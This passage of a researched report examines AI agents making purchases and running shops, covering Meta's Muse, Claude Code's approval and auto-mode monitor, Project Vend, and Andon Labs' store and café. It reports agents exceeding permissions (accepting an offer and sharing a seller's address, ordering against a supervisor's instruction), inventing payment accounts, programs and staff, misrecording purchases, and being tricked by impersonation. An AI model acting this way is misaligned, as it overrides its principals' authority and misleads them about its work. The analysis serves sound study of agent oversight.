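The article doesn't give a price. It also doesn't include a comment from Instinct, so the technical explanation is Benning's own. That explanation is plausible, and the email confirmation shows that an order went through, but only the company's records could show why.

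Benning had a similar problem with a restaurant. While she was in New York, the agent booked a dinner on an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about them. The restaurant had a no-show fee of $50 a head. Benning had the agent cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, and it agreed. A payment hold would not have stopped a booking like this, because it creates a possible charge without any payment at the time.

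### The keyboard and the "Always" button

Muse's sale of Matt Robb's keyboard went wrong because of the standing permission he had given Muse. Robb had listed a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse reply to interested buyers.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 pm and gave him Robb's address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to him from Robb's account and then told Robb what had happened.

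The price is uncertain. Mint says that Muse accepted $600, but the screenshots show that Robb had listed the keyboard at CA$15, and he complained that Muse had agreed to "a lowball price". An offer of $600 would have been about forty times the listed number. Mint also mentions a price display error, which may explain the larger figure. If the buyer offered less than CA$15, little money was at stake, and the disclosure of Robb's address was the more serious harm.

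Robb first said he had approved neither the sale nor the sharing of his address, but he corrected part of this account after reviewing the records with Meta's staff. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse had asked him during setup whether it could send automatic messages to Marketplace buyers. He could allow this once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The message template included the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer.

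Meta first replied that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). After the review, the company said it had found no breach of its privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. That second reply addresses whether the software followed the setting, but not why permission to send messages should extend to accepting an offer. The promise of a clearer prompt suggests that Meta thought the old one could mislead people.

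On a marketplace, a seller accepts an offer by sending a message, using the same button as for answering "Is this still available?" Only accepting the offer commits the seller, but a permission that covers "messages" allows both. Similarly, Heyneman's agent needed only a text message to promise a sponsorship. Robb appears to have thought of messages and deals as separate, as most sellers would.

A narrower standing permission would have kept most of the convenience. Muse could have answered questions about the keyboard's condition and accepted any offer at or above the listed price, but would have had to check with Robb before giving out his address or agreeing to a time. The prompt that SMARTmania describes offered only a one-time permission or a lasting one. Robb chose between them during setup, when he had no offer and little reason to think about one. He later told Muse never to agree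 to a pickup again without checking with him, which is roughly the permission he thought he had given originally.

Robb also suggested that Meta label automatic messages "Sent By Muse". The label would not have stopped the sale, but the buyer would have known that no person had confirmed Robb was at home.

### Habitual approval

A person who often has to approve things may stop reading them. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

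A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 in 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task and approved or refused commands. At one point, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

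The 13.6 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many bad purchases people would approve. The testers had less to lose than someone spending their own money, and because they were working in a test environment, they may have assumed that nothing could do real damage. A dangerous command is also harder to recognise than a wrong purchase, since most people can tell one product from another. And Anthropic published the study to justify a change that made its product ask for confirmation less often. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to purchases, because it comes from comparing people in the same setting who differ mainly in how many requests they had already seen.

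Anthropic found that users treat other questions differently, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those users probably just prefer another approach, but they must at least have read the plan. Plans come up less often than commands and require a decision about the whole task.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. It doesn't describe the calculation in detail, but the figure is close to what one would get by assuming that users catch every mistake they see. Inattentive users would make the reduction much smaller. An agent that asks 92 per cent of the time would show the user about 12 of the 13 errors in 100 tasks. One error would remain if the user stopped all 12, but more than 11 would remain if the user stopped only 13.6 per cent of them, as in Anthropic's experiment.

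Frequent confirmation requests also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Robb's "Allow Always" was the same kind of choice. A developer who adds more requests for safety may therefore lead users to approve all future ones in advance.

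### The case for asking less often

Interruptions are a drawback even when people pay attention. Futurism quotes the Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz, who tried Operator at its launch and "had to monitor it the entire time". She didn't mind because she was testing it, but someone using an agent to save time would. The blog thezvi wrote at the time that with the confirmations, a user saves less time but should avoid the mistakes that matter.

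The earlier rule was to ask when the expected loss from going ahead, (1 − *p*) × *L*, is greater than *c*, the cost of interrupting the principal. That rule assumes that asking always prevents the loss. If the principal catches only a fraction *a* of the mistakes they see, the agent should ask when

*a* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to make a $30 purchase that the principal wants with 90 per cent probability and that would otherwise be worthless to them. Answering a confirmation question takes 30 seconds of the principal's time, which they value at $20 an hour, so *c* is about $0.17. If the principal always reads the question, asking it saves $3 on average, far more than it costs. The average saving falls to $0.51 if they catch 17 per cent of mistakes, and to $0.15, slightly less than the cost, if they catch 5 per cent.

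If an agent is 99 per cent sure that the principal wants a $30,000 commitment, and the principal catches only 5 per cent of mistakes, asking for confirmation still saves $15 on average.

The formula also leaves out an effect that favours asking less often. Each question about a minor purchase makes the principal a little less likely to read the next one, which may be about a major purchase. An agent that asks only twice a month is more likely to get a careful answer each time.

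Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In this mode, a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

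The check does worse when an agent, trying to help, goes beyond what its user authorised, which is the kind of mistake that matters most for spending. Anthropic collected 52 real actions of this kind for an earlier test, and the check missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar before. Something similar happened with Robb's setting, where approval of one thing counted as approval of another. Anthropic doesn't regard the check as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

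The argument for asking less about purchases is strongest when the sum is small, the buyer can return the goods, the order resembles earlier ones, and a hard limit caps the total. Nora could reasonably let her agent reorder the usual cat food without asking her, using a card with £40 on it, because she could lose at most £40. The argument is weak when the seller is new, the sum is large, the purchase can't be reversed, or the principal never mentioned the item. Benning's agent chose the bikini itself, and she couldn't cancel the order, so the purchase warranted confirmation even if the bikini was cheap.

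### What a request must show

A person can approve a purchase sensibly only if the request includes the facts that might change their mind. At a minimum, these are:

- the exact item and quantity
- the seller
- the full price, including delivery, fees and tips, and the account or balance that will pay for it
- whether the buyer can cancel or return it, and until when

A good request for Nora would read, "Two 2 kg bags of the usual food from the pet shop, £24 plus £2 delivery, £26 in total from your saved card. You can cancel until the shop sends the parcel." A busy person would click just as readily on "Shall I complete your order?", which gives none of these details.

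The price the user is asked to approve should come from the shop's checkout page, because an agent's summary may contain the same mistake as its order. Operator reported a total for Fowler's eggs that was more than a third too low. ChatGPT agent lets the user look at the current state of the task before approving, which helps if the user looks. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action.

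These four facts would not show the user that a purchase was a bad deal, as with Nora's two bags at £19. The request would also need to include the cheapest alternative the agent had found, and even that wouldn't help if the agent had overlooked the cheaper listing.

In Benning's case, a complete request would have included the bikini, the shop, the price, the use of store credit as payment, and the fact that she couldn't cancel, which she learned only after the purchase. But she had received a link to approve the order and hadn't used it. A better request would have made no difference, because the order could go ahead without her answer.

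In Robb's case, the list shows why it is hard to give a lasting permission sensibly. When he chose "Allow Always", Muse couldn't have named a buyer, a price or a pickup time, because none existed yet. The prompt could at most have described the permission itself: which messages Muse would send, whether it could accept offers and how low, how long the permission would last, and that the template contained his address. If Muse had asked for permission once the offer arrived, Robb would have seen the price, the buyer and the pickup time, along with a warning that he could cancel the sale but couldn't take back his address.

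## Pricing and stock decisions in Anthropic's Project Vend

An agent can lose money while staying within its authority. Suppose Nora lets an agent run her pet shop, setting prices and ordering stock. She would save little time if she had to approve each decision, so she would depend on the agent's commercial judgment, meaning its ability to choose well among its permitted actions. In a small shop, that requires knowing what each item cost, charging more than that, seeing what customers want and what they will pay, and adjusting after a loss.

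Anthropic tested an AI agent's pricing and stock decisions in Project Vend, a shop in its office. The shop lost money in spring 2025 and did better later that year, but Anthropic changed so much about the setup in between that it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

### The first shop

*Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the project's first phase, describes a shop made up of a small fridge with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius ran the shop for about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company.

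Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Each slot held about 10 products and the storeroom about 30 of each kind, so Claudius was not to order far more than that. Staff at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more than the usual office snacks and drinks. Anthropic's published instructions set no minimum margin and did not require Claudius to look up an item's cost before quoting a price.

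Claudius could search the web, write emails, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at one time.

Claudius was wrong about parts of its business. It had not been told that its email tool could not send real emails, or that the wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs, which also restocked the fridge. Vedomosti's Russian-language article *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) adds that Claudius looked for products online but the experimenters placed the orders. Having a person make each purchase did not stop Claudius from acquiring stock at a bad price.

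Andon Labs had built the system in about three days, largely from the code for Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending machine business. The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say in *Reality*, a June 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that they expected Claudius to choose snacks by studying sales figures. They had not designed it to take special orders, but customers on Slack asked for all kinds of unusual items, and Claudius tried to supply them.

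### The metal cubes

One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others made similar requests, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without doing any research, so it sold potentially high-margin items for less than they cost.

Demand made this mistake worse. If Claudius promised cubes at $45 each and then found that they cost $60, it would lose $15 on one cube and $150 on ten. A shopkeeper who knew the cost could have charged such eager customers more.

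In *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, Sherry reads Anthropic's chart as showing that the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770 between 13 March and 17 April 2025, a loss of about $230, or 23 per cent. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to Claudius buying many metal cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid. Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*, citing The New Yorker, reports that a tungsten sale cut net worth by 17 per cent in a single day. If the shop was worth about $1,000 at the start of that day, it lost about $170, nearly three quarters of the month's loss.

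The cube purchases explain only part of the loss, for which Anthropic gives no breakdown. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a brief recovery after those purchases and then another sharp drop. Some of the loss may also have come from theft rather than pricing. The fridge had no lock, and Vedomosti points out that Claudius could not tell whether anyone was stealing from it.

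Vedomosti also argues that ignoring costs was more a design flaw than an error by Claudius, because the shop had no inventory system that showed purchase prices. This defence is fair for goods already in stock, because Claudius could recover their cost only from its notes once the order had dropped out of the context window. The defence is weaker for products Claudius had never bought, since no inventory system would have listed them. Claudius had to look for a supplier's price, and it had the tools to do so. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

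### Irn-Bru, Coke Zero and citrus fruit

Another customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The sale would have earned the shop $85 before any delivery charge and Andon Labs' handling fee, more than a third of what the shop lost over the month.

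The reply resembles what the developers wanted. Petersson told Latent Space that they meant Claudius to behave like an entrepreneur, who might stock a product if five other people asked for it too. Claudius also had instructions to stock popular products. Waiting for more requests is sensible with a $3 drink, since the shop may be left with unsold cans, but it makes little sense when one customer offers nearly seven times the cost of the only six-pack the shop would have to order. The offer may have been a joke, but Claudius could have found out by asking for the money in advance.

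Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that offered it for free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. The price may well have been above cost, but few people had a reason to pay it, and the cans took up space that could have held something the fridge didn't have.

Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once during the run, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. The increase was sensible, but at an extra 45 cents each, Claudius would have had to sell 189 of the fruit to make up for the profit it missed on the Irn-Bru, and its storeroom held about 30.

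The chart of the shop's net worth doesn't reflect this forgone profit, because net worth falls only when the shop loses something it already has. The $230 loss therefore understates the cost of poor judgment.

Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. After an employee questioned its discount codes, it announced a plan to drop them, but it was offering them again within days.

### The invented account

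Claudius took payments through Venmo, an American payment app, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers tried to pay this way or whether the shop lost any money. The payments would have failed if no such account existed, but they could have gone to a stranger if the details happened to match a real account.

Better commercial judgment would not have prevented this mistake, because an agent that knows its costs and charges a good price can still lose the sale by giving out the wrong payment account. The most reliable remedy is to have software supply the payment details so the model never has to write them.

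### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published the follow-up report, *Project Vend*, on 18 December 2025. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had not trained either model specially for shopkeeping, but it had revised the instructions and added to the rest of the scaffolding, meaning the tools, memory and procedures that help turn a model into an agent.

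| Change | What it allowed or required | Earlier weakness it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase costs in the inventory system | Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item | Selling stock below cost |
| Web browser | Claudius could check prices and delivery terms on suppliers' sites | Weak research |
| Compulsory checks | Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them | Prices and dates made up on the spot |
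| Customer management software | Claudius could track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Forgotten requests |
| Payment links | Customers could pay before Claudius ordered | Special orders that nobody paid for |
| Clothius, a merchandise agent | A separate agent designed and ordered shirts, hats and other branded goods | Too many kinds of work for one agent |

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. In the first phase, for example, Claudius might answer a request for a metal cube at once with a price that sounded reasonable. Under the new procedure, it had to find a supplier and note the cost and delivery time before making an offer. Customers generally paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares the procedure to bureaucratic checklists, which keep employees from repeating old mistakes even if they don't remember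 them.

The payment links would also have helped with the Irn-Bru. Claudius could have sent the customer a link for $100 and ordered the six-pack once the money arrived, at almost no risk. If the software filled in the account details, as it normally does for such links, Claudius would also have had no opportunity to invent an account.

Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself. Anthropic withheld that tool so that Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. This check protected against bad purchases but not bad sale prices, because Claudius could set prices on its own.

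### What happened to the margins

According to Anthropic, weeks with a negative profit margin, in which the shop spent more than it earned, were "largely eliminated" as the second phase went on. That result covers all of the shop's locations, which by then included a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of a video by Anthropic, describes the profit from this part of the experiment as "a modest amount of money".

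The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits new models and tools with finally making the agent profitable. But Anthropic's own report says the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The report also doesn't say whether the margins include the cost of running the models or the staff time spent supporting them. For a shop this small, those costs could easily exceed the profit.

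The improvement was incomplete. Clothius made a decent profit on many items but sold hats bearing the shop's name very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Some of the tungsten cubes became profitable, which got much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave logos on them. Because the laser lowered the cost of an engraved cube, the profits are weak evidence that the agents had become better at pricing.

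In the video, Anthropic says the business stabilised after new agents were added and their architecture was changed. In its written report, Anthropic gives more credit to tools and procedures, and suggests that the shop may have made money despite Seymour Cash, the agent it had appointed to supervise Claudius.

### Why the cause is uncertain

Anthropic changed both the model and the tools between the first and second phases, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to run the shop with the newer model and the old tools, then compare its average margin with the first phase's. Nobody ran a shop that way for long enough to make the comparison.

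Suppose the margin rose by 30 percentage points. If the new model would have gained 25 points with the old tools, the model change explains most of the increase. If it would have gained only 5, the new tools mattered more, either by themselves or because the new model used them better than the old one could. Anthropic's results are consistent with either case.

Anthropic also says the phases were not completely separate, because it kept adjusting the system throughout. Backlund says in Latent Space that the first Claudius had to switch between perhaps ten Slack conversations at once, while its successor ran as several parallel branches that each handled one conversation and shared some memory. This change may have reduced confusion over orders regardless of which model was running.

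The customers also changed. Many had tried to trick the shop from the beginning, and Willison, in *Project Vend*, wondered about the agent's gullibility as soon as he read about the set-up. By the second phase, Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which Anthropic acknowledges helped. Even without any improvement, the agent would have earned more once customers asked for fewer deals.

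Anthropic could have switched between the combinations of model and tools at random from week to week, so that tired and energetic customers used each one equally often. It described the project as a free-form experiment, an approach that works well for finding unexpected failures but is much less suited to explaining an improvement.

Other evidence suggests that both factors matter. Vending-Bench gives every model the same tools. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the benchmark's second version, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. Models can thus differ widely in a simulation, but a newer model wasn't enough by itself in Andon Labs' real shops.

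### Andon Labs' other machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (28 August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. By then, six language models had run the machines, more than 500 people had used them, and total sales had passed $14,000. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though the Andon Labs team regularly intervened. Some of the models were from OpenAI, so poor commercial judgment was not limited to Claude.

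An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer asked whether that included a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added one to the order for $1. Another customer found nothing in stock that he wanted, so the agent offered him $50 of store credit for $1.

A third customer then asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. He told it to redo the sum, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, so he paid no money. After another $13 of orders, he had $48,987 of credit left.

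Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the shop would have lost that much only if it had supplied the goods. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It also called the customer's $1,000 a major injection of cash, although it had earlier said he paid with credit. The agent later cancelled the orders.

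Sonnet 4 is also the model Anthropic used at the start of Project Vend's second phase. Andon Labs anonymized its examples and doesn't list the tools this agent had, so the case can't be compared with a particular stage of Anthropic's shop. It does show that moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 didn't rule out absurd prices. The agent could multiply $50 by 1,000, but its main mistake was failing to see that the result was a reason to refuse.

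People prevented the largest losses. A customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to make the final purchase and nobody placed the order. Another agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms on behalf of a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget. The email failed human review and was never sent.

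The report describes other inventions similar to the Venmo account. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon basket and stopped before the last click. When Backlund questioned it, the agent named the program and listed its inputs, but the program did not exist. A different model, asked who made sure prices were fair, made up a pricing team with four named members. Andon Labs found that nearly all its examples of deception involved inventing something to please a customer. An agent asked where to send money may make up an account for the same reason if it doesn't have the details.

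### Helpfulness, missing tools and the agent's aim

Anthropic attributes the first shop's losses mainly to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to do what customers asked, and to its lack of scaffolding for running a business. Petersson agrees about the training. He told Latent Space that he suspects the models are still helpful assistants "deep down", however firmly they are instructed to pursue profit.

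Helpfulness explains the low prices and the Happy Hour well, since those mistakes all favoured the customer. It does not explain the failure to order Irn-Bru. The order would have pleased the customer and earned the shop $85, so a desire either to help or to make a profit should have led the agent to place it. Helpfulness also poorly explains the decision to keep selling Coke Zero at $3.00, which helped nobody.

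Missing tools explain other errors, since Claudius could easily forget a cost that no system displayed or a request that no system recorded. But it could have judged the Irn-Bru offer from the customer's message and a web search, and a customer had told it that Coke Zero was available for free.

These cases suggest a third explanation, that Claudius could repeat that it was supposed to make a profit but had no stable grasp of that aim, so the aim did not consistently guide its actions. The Happy Hour agent is good evidence for this. A customer had asked it to put scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs observed that it seemed far more focused on raising those scores than on profit. It gave the customer who took the $50,000 of credit ten out of ten for both.

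On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. In Futurism's article, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, says earlier models were often in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and that newer ones understand their situation fairly well.

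Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible, effectively counteracted the constant stream of customer requests. A reminder would not have helped models that couldn't understand the goal, so they seem to have understood it but lost track of it as new messages came in. Reminders are a form of scaffolding, so Anthropic can be right that better tools and procedures would fix much of the problem, even if the weakness lies in the model.

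The three explanations work best in combination. Training for helpfulness explains why the prices were too low and rarely too high, and a weak hold on its goal explains why Claudius repeated mistakes it had just acknowledged. The new tools and checks compensated for both, because Claudius no longer had to remember a cost or decide whether to look it up. The later margins are therefore a weak measure of the model's own judgment. They also don't show whether Claudius got better at recognising unusual opportunities, because a rule about checking costs doesn't help an agent that never makes an offer.

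### The shop in 2026

By June 2026 the founders were much more positive. Backlund told the Latent Space podcast that Claudius, now running on the latest Sonnet model, had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. One of the hosts described the machine as profitable but gave no figures. The agents could also buy from Amazon themselves, and Claudius once completed an order before reading a message from the supervising agent telling it not to.

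*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson, who runs the company that builds these systems, as saying of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." The article doesn't compare the business with a shop run by a person. It also describes a test in which around 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down requests for firearms and edible insects and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel stationery.

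Dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo lost track of several orders. It recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Customer management software doesn't prevent this kind of error if the agent fills in the records itself. Vendo's notes would have been a reliable record of its purchases only if they had come from the suppliers' order confirmations.

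## Buying decisions in an AI-run shop, an AI-run café and simulated businesses

Project Vend's customers worked for an AI company, and many of them enjoyed tricking the agent. In August 2025, Andon Labs judged the agents it had tested in such offices "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves, because they struggled with long-term planning and general judgment. Eight months later, the company put newer models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both have larger budgets and serve the public, including many curious visitors. Reports from the two places discuss strange purchases much more than giveaways.

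### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. Its AI agent, Luna, ran at first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, deciding what to sell and how much to charge. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit. Andon Labs itself signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and according to Fortune it also formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired.

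Luna can order goods without asking anyone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no person had approved. Luna writes that it turns to the "Board", apparently the people who oversee it at Andon Labs, when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Andon Labs' agents have often made things up, so Luna's description of its own work is weak evidence, but the stock on the shelves is consistent with it.

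*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes a shop with empty front windows, no price tags, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a lot of candles. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* adds that the shop sells tungsten cubes, the product behind Project Vend's steepest loss.

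Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. This was a milder mistake than the cubes in Project Vend, because candles keep for years and the shop can still sell them at full price if enough customers come. Meanwhile, they tie up money and shelf space that could have gone to goods people wanted. Luna may have judged each kind separately, without considering how many candles the shop needed in total. Backlund similarly said that Luna can do each task, such as buying items and setting reasonable prices, but may lack a strategic element.

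Luna also put 1,000 toilet-seat covers on sale. This is harder to defend because, although a shop might need them for its own washroom, few people go to a boutique to buy them.

Some of Luna's buying was sensible. Its blog post mentions deals to sell art on consignment, which normally means the shop pays the artist only after a sale. Consignment is a good way for a new shop to learn what its customers like, because unsold pictures take up space but cost the shop no money.

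Luna also made mistakes with the staff schedule. It assigned too few people to the busy weekend hours until the plan changed after a discussion with the team. On some days, it left the shop without any staff.

### Rent and the break-even point

By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life, which gives no breakdown. Sales in the first weeks were about $2,000. If the two figures cover the same period, the shop's costs were about $15,000, and one month's rent would have been half of that. A hypothetical $1,000 wasted by Luna on surplus candles would make up less than a tenth of the loss, or none of it if the accounts value unsold stock at what the shop paid.

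The rent comes to about $250 a day. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, but it isn't clear whether this means sales or what remains after paying for the goods. For sales, the calculation is

break-even sales = daily fixed costs ÷ gross margin

where the gross margin is the share of the price left after the shop has paid for the item. With a margin of 50 per cent, sales of $500 would leave $250, which covers the rent and nothing else. Adding one worker for eight hours at $20 an hour raises the fixed costs to $410 and the break-even point to $820. Luna's estimate would therefore be too low if it refers to sales, unless Andon Labs pays the wages from a separate budget. If $500 is the amount left after paying for the goods, it would cover the rent and one worker, but the shop would have to sell about $1,000 worth of goods a day.

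On either reading, the shop was far from breaking even. Sales of $2,000 over two weeks would average about $140 a day. Felix Johnson, the store lead, told a reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that the staff were not pushing sales, so the low sales are only partly evidence about Luna's choice of products.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. They were more hopeful about the full three years because they plan to replace Luna's model whenever a better one appears. Before Luna bought anything, Andon Labs had committed to $270,000 in rent for that period. Luna's entire budget would cover only about 13 months of it.

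### What Mona ordered

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and gives instructions to human baristas over Slack. According to the Associated Press's *The barista is human* (2026), Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out operational details by itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

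Mona also bought things the café couldn't use. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week although the café has no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put its oddest purchases on a shelf visible to customers, which they named the "Hall of Shame".

The published accounts don't give prices for these orders. The table uses plausible ones to show roughly how much money was involved.

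| Order | Problem | Assumed price | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 rubber gloves | More than a tiny café needs for some time | $10 per 100 | $300 |
| Four first-aid kits | One would probably do | $40 each | $160 |
| 6,000 napkins | More than a tiny café needs for some time | $2 per 100 | $120 |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes | No dish on the menu uses them | $3 per kg | $68 |
| 120 eggs | The café has no stove | $0.35 each | $42 |
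| **Total** | | | **$690** |

The gloves and napkins weren't clearly bad deals. If two baristas each used ten pairs of gloves a day, 3,000 gloves would last 75 days. At one napkin per customer and 50 customers a day, the napkins would last 120 days. Neither product spoils, and large packs are often cheaper per item. The eggs and tomatoes were bad deals, but they were probably among the cheapest orders.

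The Associated Press reports that much of the $16,000 spent went on one-time setup costs. At the prices in the table, the strange orders would make up about 4 per cent of that total. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, uses the Associated Press's figures but is almost certainly wrong to write that Mona used up over three quarters of its budget by buying needless supplies.

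Mona's everyday ordering was also poor. Within 48 hours, it placed ten orders with one supplier and incurred $106 in delivery fees. If the fee was the same for each order, combining them into one order a day would have saved about $85. Mona also missed wholesalers' deadlines. Landymore reports that it ordered too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

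Leftover bread isn't always a mistake. Suppose the bread for a sandwich costs $1 and the café makes $5 on each sandwich. Being one portion short costs $5, while having one left over costs $1. A good manager would keep adding bread to the order until the chance of selling the last portion fell to one in six, and would then have some left on most days. Leftover bread therefore doesn't show that Mona ordered badly, unless the surplus was large or continued after sales figures were available. Missing the deadline is a clear mistake, because it leaves the café without bread when it could have sold sandwiches.

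Mona's electricity contract may end up costing more than the goods on the shelf. The Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, from tportal, says that Swedish businesses rely on the digital ID system BankID, which Mona couldn't use. Mona chose suppliers that didn't require it, and signed a three-year contract with the energy company Vattenfall without comparing prices. If the contract costs $20 a month more than the cheapest alternative, the café will overpay by $720 over three years. The contract's length is also a risk, since nobody has said how long the café will stay open.

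Mona asked for help with the business registration and tax returns, where it couldn't avoid BankID. When choosing a supplier, however, it seems to have let the missing login limit its options. A careful human assistant without BankID would have asked a colleague who had it for help.

### Facts about the premises

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suspects that Mona's ordering problems come from its limited context window. Once an earlier order is no longer in the window, "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This would explain repeated orders for napkins or gloves. Luna had a similar lapse in August. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder.

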